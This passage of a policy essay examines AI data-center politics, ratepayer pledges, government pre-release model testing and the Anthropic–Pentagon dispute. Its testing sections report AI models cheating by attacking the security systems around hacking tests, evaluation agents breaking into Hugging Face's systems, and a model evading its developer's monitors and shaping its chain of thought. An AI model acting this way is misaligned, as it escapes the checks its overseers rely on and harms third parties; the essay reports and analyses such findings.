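|---|---|---|
| No data center | $500 million | $500 |
| The data center needs upgrades costing $100 million a year | $600 million | $400 |
| It needs upgrades costing $400 million a year | $900 million | $600 |
| It needs the same $400 million of upgrades, and pays for those and nothing else | $900 million | $500 |
| The utility builds the $400 million of upgrades, and the data center never opens | $900 million | $900 |

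Households break even when the upgrades cost $250 million a year. At that point each new kilowatt-hour adds 5 cents to the cost of the grid, the same as the old average. If the upgrades cost less, the data center lowers everyone's bill, because it helps pay for lines that already exist. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* makes this argument for a project in Michigan, saying that the company's contribution to the grid's fixed costs can benefit the local utility's other customers. This is possible, but it depends on figures that the state commission has to check.

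The table leaves out the price of the power itself. If the new demand pushes up the regional price by one cent per kilowatt-hour, each household pays another $100 a year, even when the data center's owner has paid for every new wire. That would cancel the saving in the table's second row.

### The ratepayer pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Under the terms in Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies will "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation to cover their data centers' needs and pay for all the grid upgrades those data centers require. They will pay "whether they use the electricity or not", which protects households if a data center never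 opens.

As written, the pledge covers every way in which the example raised bills, but it isn't binding. The proclamation contains no penalty and assigns no agency to check compliance. The companies are to "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and state governments, so even a company that intends to keep the pledge needs a state commission to approve the arrangement.

Some commissions had already gone further. In July 2025, eight months before the pledge, Ohio's commission ordered the utility AEP Ohio to charge large new data centers for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. Data center owners remain bound by that rule when the president changes. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) describes a broader trend of state and regional bodies acting on their own, including a Texas proposal to make developers show that a site is ready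 before the grid operator studies it.

The best evidence of compliance would be each project's signed contracts and approved rates. For its largest Ohio site, OpenAI has published only another promise, that the developer will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and new lines. It is also hard to credit the White House with the idea, because OpenAI and Microsoft had both announced in January that they would pay their own way, partly in response to local anger.

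The administration expanded the pledge on July 23, adding 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers by MeriTalk's count. The utilities' signatures probably matter more than the governors', because a utility negotiates the contract and proposes the rates. But a utility earns a profit on most of what it builds, so it has a reason to favour large upgrades no matter who pays for them. Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that most Republican governors were signing, while Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them. He also noted that energy experts doubted the pledge would do much for consumers.

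### Polls and votes

Polls suggest that data centers are unpopular, though their questions and samples differ too much to show a trend. In a September 2025 poll reported by Fortune (2025), 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. In an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, reports that 56% of voters in midterm exit polling called data centers a "major" factor in their vote for Congress, though that figure doesn't show which way the issue moved them.

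The local votes went more clearly against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them outright. All seven Illinois measures went against development, though some were only advisory. One Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

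Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centers, as Mahoney found in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The country as a whole is probably less hostile, because more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organised. Some towns also passed bans before any developer had applied, so not all of the forty defeats stopped a project. In an earlier vote in June, residents of Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86% to 14%, which stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

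Statewide limits have been harder to pass. Maine's legislature approved a temporary ban, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says communities across the country then turned to local ballot measures. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a statewide ban on data centers of 25 megawatts or more. Pressure for state action will grow in 2027, because the incoming governors of Georgia, Maine and Texas have all called for some kind of pause.

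### OpenAI's compacts and the Pike County project

Two days after the vote, OpenAI published a National Community Compact, a list of promises to the places where it builds. Sataua (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*. The company will pay for its electricity and the infrastructure it needs, with financial guarantees in case it cancels or shrinks a project. It will publish construction plans, commission independent noise studies and report how much water and power each site uses. It won't require public officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before negotiating, with exceptions for security and trade secrets.

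OpenAI said it had been preparing the promises since before the election, and *Behind the Curtain* supports this. Two days before the vote, it described the plan, which included model state laws to give residents a say in projects (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The company had also written to Texas in August, offering to work with the legislature, the utility commission and local governments (Ruddarraju, 2026). So OpenAI was engaging with state and local governments before voters pressured it to, though local protests had been giving it reasons to do so for months.

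Its new name for data centers, "compute campuses", has impressed few people. "You can't rename your way out of a problem," brand strategist Allen Adamson told Sataua. Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expected residents to keep seeing "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy costs.

The largest test is in Pike County, Ohio, at the Energy Department's Portsmouth site. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about eight gigawatts of computing capacity there, on private and federal land. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. It also counts "more than $160 million" in benefits to the county and the state, but $84 million of that is credit for OpenAI's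 coding software, offered to Ohio students.

The national compact may not fully apply to the Pike County project, because its promise to give residents a say covers future sites that OpenAI owns and operates, and OpenAI will be a tenant there. The company plans a separate Ohio compact, which it says will turn its principles into specific public measures.

Meanwhile, the county has been negotiating its own deal with SB Energy. Pike County (2026) published proposed terms on November 18 and asked for public comments before reaching a final agreement. SB Energy would pay local schools and governments $1.5 billion, mostly over 15 years, in exchange for a property tax exemption on its buildings over the same period. This is almost forty times OpenAI's $40 million grant fund for the county, but it replaces taxes. The total also assumes that SB Energy builds all seventeen planned buildings, and would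 fall to about $526 million if it built only five. The county could ask for binding payments because it had something the developer needed, unlike residents who rely on a voluntary compact.

### Does the president's backing speed up construction?

Pike County is also the best available case for federal help. OpenAI thanked the Trump administration for helping to redevelop the federal part of the site, and the first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028. But OpenAI says this phase will largely use AEP's existing infrastructure, which may explain the early date better than officials' actions do. The later phases need new power plants, transmission lines, permits and environmental reviews.

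The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) forecasts that a January 2026 intervention in the power market of PJM, whose region includes Ohio, will produce the largest development of power plants in American history. If it does, that would speed up data centers and hold down bills at the same time, which no local compact can do.

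On private land, the president's support hasn't changed the outcome of local votes. Neither the pledge nor Trump's permitting order lets a developer ignore a zoning ban. A developer who loses a vote can look for another town, and Mathis cites Politico's judgment that the election results will probably make data centers more expensive without stopping their spread. But by the rough estimate in the previous section, a year's delay before construction costs a developer about $3.5 billion per gigawatt. A lost referendum that sends a developer back to the beginning could cancel all the savings from a faster federal grid study.

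### Does closeness to a president harden opposition?

AI executives have publicly agreed with Trump on data centers. In September 2026 Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of G20 ministers that he "really" loved a post in which Trump called data centers a source of prosperity. He also highlighted Anthropic's support for the ratepayer pledge, as Curi reported in *Lutnick* (2026). Two months later, Democrats won governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to restrict data centers. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and beat him.

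The industry's association with Trump may have turned some Democrats against it, and a pledge that the White House offered mainly to Republican governors can't have helped. But the opposition also includes many of Trump's own voters. Urbana, which passed its ban with at least around 70% of the vote, is the seat of an Ohio county where Trump won over two thirds of the vote in 2024. Unless the city votes very differently from the rest of the county, many people there must have supported both Trump and the ban. Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the Ohio measures, is bipartisan. A week after the election, the Republican senator Josh Hawley endorsed a nationwide moratorium.

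Worry about bills explains this pattern better than dislike of the president. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he canvassed brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time". Davis is an activist, not a pollster, but bills also dominated the campaigns for Georgia's utility commission.

We can't tell from the statewide races whether voters were angry with Trump or worried about their electricity bills, because both concerns favored the same candidate. Ruddock describes how Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, linked data centers to the general cost of living, and other Democrats did much the same. The local measures avoid this problem because they had no candidates, but their results don't show each voter's party or reasons. A company could test the effect of the president's support by surveying residents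 about one proposed data center and telling only a random half of them that the president supports it.

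## Does working with the government make AI safer?

Companies mostly want officials to move faster on energy, but the case for engaging with them on safety is that federal agencies know things about threats that a company can't find out by itself.

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else. Its staff chose the training data, can run the model with the safeguards switched off, and usually see a dangerous ability before any outsider. They know much less about the people who might misuse it. If a model gives a detailed answer about making a nerve agent, the company's chemists can check whether the answer is right, but not whether it solves the problem holding up a particular terrorist group, because information about that is probably classified. Intelligence analysts may know where the group is stuck, but without access to the model they can't tell whether it would help.

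The government also has legal powers that no company has. A developer whose model can break into federal computer systems can hold the model back, but it can't prosecute people who attack those systems or order the agencies to repair them.

If a company and the government examine a model together before release, they should catch dangers that neither would catch alone. This only works if the government's testers find things the company missed and the company then changes something in response. The argument applies mainly to weapons and cyberattacks, where classified knowledge helps most. Intelligence agencies have no obvious advantage in judging whether a model would deceive its own developers, and a good private testing group might do just as well.

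### How a pre-release test works

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. By November it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they published their results.

Under these agreements, government testers get access to a model before the public does. Developers often supply a version with weakened or missing safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, the testing body.) Testers can then learn what the model is able to do, rather than mostly how well it refuses, which matters because somebody may later find a way around the refusals.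 Specialists from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, so the company decides what to do about a finding. The agreements give testers no known power to block a release, but according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the administration hasn't disclosed the terms.

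The clearest case of a test making a product safer is from 2025, when government testers attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses specific to AI, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day of the testers' report (BrainAI Pro, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Any company would want to fix such flaws once it knew of them, so the government's contribution was to find them.

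UK AISI had deeper access to OpenAI's systems that year. Its testers spent months attacking the protections against biological misuse, met the company roughly every week and used testing resources that aren't public. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. This work depended on access and skilled testers, not on an American company's standing with a president. Britain funds such testers much more generously than the United States does.

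### What survived the change of president

The institute kept operating after Trump revoked Biden's main AI order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It stayed at NIST and kept the job of finding vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

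The testing agreements survived too. In May 2026 CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. This is probably the best evidence that engaging with every administration helps safety. If the companies had treated the institute as a Democratic project and stopped sending it models in 2025, Lutnick would have had much less reason to keep it.

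The surviving body, now called CAISI, is fairly weak, though. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since.

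Control has also been moving toward the president's staff. Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the testing agency around April. By October the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Others argued that being closer to Trump could bring the testers more prominence and perhaps more money, which could also be true.

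The Associated Press also reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That claim was too broad or is now out of date, because NIST's list of CAISI publications in early December included new draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027. But the model assessments listed for 2026 were of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so the public cannot read what CAISI found in the American models that companies submitted before release.

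### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several agencies to set up a voluntary framework within 60 days, with three main stages:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
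2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, can use the model to find and repair weaknesses early.

The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Under the order, none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

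Companies influenced the terms. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then commented on a draft of the framework.

The administration finished the framework by early August but didn't publish it. According to Axios, under it the models would be stored in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from more than one office would share the review. Companies at the August briefing weren't allowed to scan or photograph the text, so they relied largely on memory.

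Parts of the framework are worth keeping secret. If the NSA published its benchmark, attackers would learn which abilities worried the government most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But the order classified only the benchmark and the threshold. Asked about the unclassified parts, a White House official said their status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Publishing how long a review can last, who conducts it and how a company can object would be of little use to an attacker.

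The secrecy harms safety as well as fairness. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported worries that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy too. If one of them builds a dangerous model, the framework won't help unless that lab knows how to use it.

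### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a government review before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access. Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

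OpenAI complied but objected in public, saying in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It said it had agreed because this looked like the best route to a wider release within weeks. This is roughly how productive engagement is supposed to work, though OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's best models off the market.

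CAISI did more testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he didn't describe any of them (Smillie (2026), *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders can't identify the changes from the safeguards OpenAI announced with the preview, because those came before the testing. They included automatic checks on the model's answers, reviews of suspicious accounts and more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent on simulated attacks. Comparing OpenAI's safety documents from June 26 and July 9 would show what OpenAI chose to disclose, but not which changes the government had asked for or whether they reduced any risk.

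### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was more dangerous. On August 7 the company announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, meaning the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to test the model with government agencies and safety organisations. On September 2 Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it, and said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). OpenAI released Astra the next day.

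This time the company described its changes in detail. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, tightened security and added monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. With the usual outside safeguards switched off for both models, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

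These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI credits them to its own safety rules and to lessons from an incident that summer, when AI agents running a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the government's review. Officials may have wanted their part kept confidential, or they may have asked for little that OpenAI wasn't already doing, and an outsider can't tell which.

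Private testers offer a partial check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the security company Irregular. In Irregular's main test, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break out of the official release of a widely used browser. These results may not conflict, because the two sets of tests used different targets and methods. A published government assessment would help settle how dangerous the model is, but NIST's list doesn't include one.

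OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the running notes a model produces as it reasons. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This matters a great deal for safety, but it falls outside CAISSI's focus, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". By July 2026 UK AISI had a team attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, so a company worried about this risk might learn more from UK AISI than from CAISSI.

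### Is a voluntary review really a licence?

The White House denies that it licenses AI models. After reports that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official said that no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

Adam Conner makes the opposite case in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps add up to a licensing system, even though no single step created one. The government restricted Anthropic's models, then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Having seen what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, but people on the right reached the same conclusion. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation called the June order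 a de facto involuntary licensing regime when Trump signed it, and repeated the charge in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) as the GPT-5.6 restrictions emerged.

The best test of whether the reviews are voluntary would be for a company to refuse one, release its model anyway, and see whether it was punished. OpenAI cooperated both times, so its experience can't answer the question. But even without knowing that refusal would be punished, most executives would cooperate to avoid a moderate chance of losing months of sales, and the June export controls made that chance look real.

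Calling the review voluntary also protects the government from legal challenge. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have required permission without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have stopped it from trying. An informal request is much harder to challenge in court because the company has agreed to it. A licensing law would normally require officials to apply known criteria and give reasons, and would let a company appeal. A company under informal pressure may face the same delay without these protections.

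Conner gives hypothetical examples of abuse. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The free-market James Madison Institute worries that an administration could demand concessions from companies in exchange for approval. There is no public evidence that any of this happened with GPT-5.6 or Astra, but the framework is unpublished, so there might be none even if it had.

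Both sides of this argument can accept government control over dangerous models. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action arbitrary, but reports that Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

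### Who teaches the testers?

Companies' knowledge makes them useful to the government, but it also gives them a chance to shape the rules. CAISSI's budget is tiny by the industry's standards. Assuming an hour of chip time costs about $1.50, the simulated attacks on GPT-5.6 cost OpenAI around $1 million, a tenth of CAISSI's annual budget. Testers with so little money will depend on the developer to explain its model, and probably to suggest what to test.

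The unpublished framework gives some reason for concern. After the Hugging Face incident, requiring companies to report such events publicly would have been an obvious improvement. Industry sent back edits to a draft, and the final text had no process for public incident reporting, as Axios reported in September. The earlier draft may not have had one either, since Trump's order hadn't asked for it. Publishing the drafts and the companies' comments would show whether companies had removed one.

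The worry about startups raised over California's SB 53 also applies to reviews. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that government licensing can become a "competitive moat". A startup probably can't keep a team of experts in Washington for two weeks, as OpenAI can. A high threshold for covered models would spare most startups, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

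OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is some evidence against the idea that companies want weak testers. Better-funded testers could form their own judgments, but they could also finish reviews faster, which OpenAI would like.

### What a testing law would change

The main reply to all these objections is that Congress is slow. Altman told Axios that when he first testified to lawmakers in 2023, he expected them to set up a basic framework for advanced AI. Three years later they hadn't. The administration went from an order to a finished framework in about nine weeks. If a model with new hacking abilities is a month from release, an informal review is much better than a bill still in committee.

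Speed is a good argument for using informal review in an emergency, but a weaker one for leaving it informal afterwards. New York has passed a law for large AI developers, and the differences are already clear:

| | CAISSI agreements | June 2026 framework | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that sign | Companies that volunteer | AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
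| What they do | Submit models for testing | Give early access to covered models | Register, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Are the terms public? | No | No | Yes |
| Can a new president end it? | Yes | Yes | No, though Congress could override it |

A New York law requires companies to register by January 1, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). It applies whether or not a company is on good terms with the governor. But the law is mainly about disclosure, and doesn't give anyone the classified knowledge that makes federal testing valuable. LawAI, a legal research group, wants to go further by combining mandatory incident reporting with the power to investigate serious incidents.

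A federal testing law could combine compulsory access with the government's expertise. It should probably not specify the tests, because they go out of date too quickly. OpenAI has already retired the tests it used to decide whether earlier models had reached its "High" level in cybersecurity, since new models do too well on them. Astra got a perfect score on one of the replacements, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because it had seen some of the flaws in training. Congress could instead decide which models need a test, how long the government has to run it, who sees the results and where a company can appeal. CAISI could then change the tests as needed.

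WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to question CAISI's capacity and independence, which may make a law requiring developers to hand over models for testing more likely. Companies would still have plenty to volunteer, because legislators can't easily force engineers to mention an odd result that worried them. Officials will hear about such results only if the engineers trust them, and engineers may find it easier to trust testers who can't delay a release for political reasons.

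## Do companies owe an elected government their cooperation?

The cases for engaging with officials on energy and safety both depend on the talks getting results. In March 2026 Sam Altman gave a different kind of reason, that companies owe something to a government because voters chose it.

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own agreement hours after the government broke with Anthropic, and its CEO, Sam Altman, defended the decision, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026).

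### Altman's argument

On March 5 Altman told an investor conference that elected officials should decide the limits of AI in national defence. AlterNet's *'Opportunistic and sloppy'* quotes him calling the democratic process "messy", with "some deep flaws", but better than every other system. Abandoning it because some people dislike "the person or people currently in charge" would be bad for society, he said. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

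1. An elected government should have more power than unelected companies, and elected officials should decide how the military may use AI.
2. The process that puts those officials in office has deep flaws but works better than any alternative.
3. A company that withholds its work because it dislikes the people in charge abandons that process.
4. Abandoning the process harms society, whoever is in office.
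5. So companies should not withhold their work because they dislike who is in charge.

Few of Altman's critics dispute the first two premises. Altman wrote in a later essay that the democratic process must stay more powerful than companies, and Platformer's sceptical *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agreed "wholeheartedly". Anthropic's Dario Amodei also accepts that the Pentagon "makes military decisions", in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). People who worry about AI catastrophes have their own reason to agree. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, though as one of the more reversible ones.

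The third premise is much weaker, because it treats refusing to work for a government as rejecting the election that produced it. Someone who voted against a president and then turns down a job in his administration hasn't abandoned democracy. A large company's refusal matters more than one job applicant's because it has larger effects, but those effects don't make it a rejection of the election.

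The conclusion also leaves a company free, as a default policy would, to refuse for reasons other than dislike of the people in charge. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, points out that both the Biden and Trump administrations had agreed to Anthropic's restrictions before the Pentagon changed its mind. If Anthropic wanted the same limits under both presidents, dislike of Trump can't be the only reason for them.

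Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence contractor Anduril, defends a stronger rule that would cover Anthropic's refusal. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a defence company which goes "beyond the law" in choosing its customers is asking for a "corporatocracy". His rule seems too broad. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the law allowed those sales, that decision also broke Luckey's rule, yet it doesn't seem to have harmed American democracy.

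### Officeholders, contracts and vetoes

The first premise is about the government as a whole, while the third is about whoever holds office now. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is not elected, so his democratic authority comes from the president and the statutes Congress has passed. Gruber (2026), who sympathises with the worry about corporate rule, observes that Congress was absent from the dispute. A company that rejects a secretary's terms has therefore not defied any decision by Congress.

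Gizmodo points out that OpenAI operates in nearly every country, including many other democracies. If winning an election entitles a government to a company's cooperation, Canada's government is also entitled to OpenAI's. Altman could reply that an American company owes more to its own country, which seems reasonable, but then the duty depends partly on nationality. Gizmodo also predicts that OpenAI would never defer to a Democratic president in the same way. The company did sign Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, which is some evidence against this, but those required little of it.

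The Pentagon was also asking for a contract, and nobody has a general duty to sign one. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, argues this in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He says democracy requires elected leaders to make national security decisions, but it doesn't require private people to supply their labour for any purpose on the government's terms. Officials need a law to compel a company. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. Anthropic could have challenged an order under that act in court, but would have had to obey it if it lost.

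The two sides agree on a surprising amount. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon may choose other contractors, and Wiblin thinks ending the contract would have been fine. Altman, the best-known defender of the argument from democratic legitimacy, doesn't think it lets officials retaliate against a supplier that refuses them. He opposed punishing Anthropic with a supply-chain risk designation. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reports that he called it "a very bad decision" in a public question session.

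It is harder to say when refusing a particular use turns into overriding public policy. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei tried to draw the line by separating "high-level usage areas" from operational decisions. Under this distinction, Anthropic could exclude fully autonomous weapons but could not object to a particular strike. Luckey's best objection is that the two can't be separated this neatly. Even a mild term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and a supplier that can enforce the term gets a say in those decisions.

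By this standard, OpenAI's agreement may give a company more control than Anthropic's did. Altman said that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". But OpenAI said that it decides which requests its models refuse, has engineers working alongside the military, and can change the safeguards at its own discretion. It claimed this gave it "far more influence over outcomes" than a fixed contract term would. If so, OpenAI's staff can affect individual military requests after the contract is signed. That is closer to what Luckey fears than a written exclusion that both sides can read beforehand.

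The number of alternative suppliers also matters. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting a frontier model, because OpenAI was ready to provide one. If every frontier developer had refused, or if Anthropic's model had been far ahead of the rest, the same refusal would have worked as a veto. Unfortunately, a refusal is therefore easiest to justify on democratic grounds when it is least able to prevent the use the company objects to.

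### When refusal protects democracy

The case against Altman's third premise is strongest where the requested use would damage the democratic process. Winning an election gives officials authority only within the limits of the Constitution. Deseret News (2026) reports that Amodei based his refusal partly on the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches.

The Pentagon's natural answer is that its contract covers only lawful uses, so it already excludes unconstitutional surveillance. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) points out that if mass surveillance is already unlawful, Anthropic's exception would not restrict the Pentagon any further, which makes the Pentagon's opposition puzzling. The title implies that officials planned to do what the exception rules out. But they may have objected to a supplier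 writing limits into a military contract, a reasonable objection even if they never meant to cross those limits.

Amodei argues that some mass surveillance is legal. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Analysts have never had time to study such records for everyone, but AI could automatically combine them into a profile of each person. On this account, Congress never chose to permit that kind of surveillance, because it wrote the law when nobody could carry it out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that a promise to obey the law means little if officials are willing to ignore it.

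In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, explains how AI could weaken the checks on a president. A government that wanted to spy on its whole population used to need many helpers. About one percent of East Germany's 16 million people, or around 160,000, served as informants, and any of them could have leaked or refused. AI agents would do neither if their controllers had trained them to obey.

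Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI. Its leaders could order audits of thousands of political enemies, and a model handling one audit could not tell that it was politically motivated. A human auditor who reads the news after work might notice the pattern.

If software replaces the people who could have refused, the company that supplies it is one of the few parties still able to refuse. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* argues that companies must defend civil liberties themselves when other checks are failing. It cites reports that the Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed Google, Reddit, Meta and Discord for information on users who criticised immigration enforcement. Surveillance of critics can make people afraid to oppose the government, and elections only hold officials to account if people can oppose them. A company that refuses to supply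 such surveillance is arguably protecting the process that, under Altman's second premise, it should trust.

Altman accepts part of this. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he promised not to carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". Like Amodei, he relied on his own reading of the Constitution rather than on what Congress might authorise. The two chief executives disagree about how to write and enforce the limits, but neither thinks a company must supply whatever elected officials permit.

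### The unelected veto

The obvious reply is that nobody chose Altman or Amodei to interpret the Constitution. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that the Pentagon answers to an elected president, while Amodei answers to no voter. Amodei conceded in November that "no one" had elected him, according to Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*

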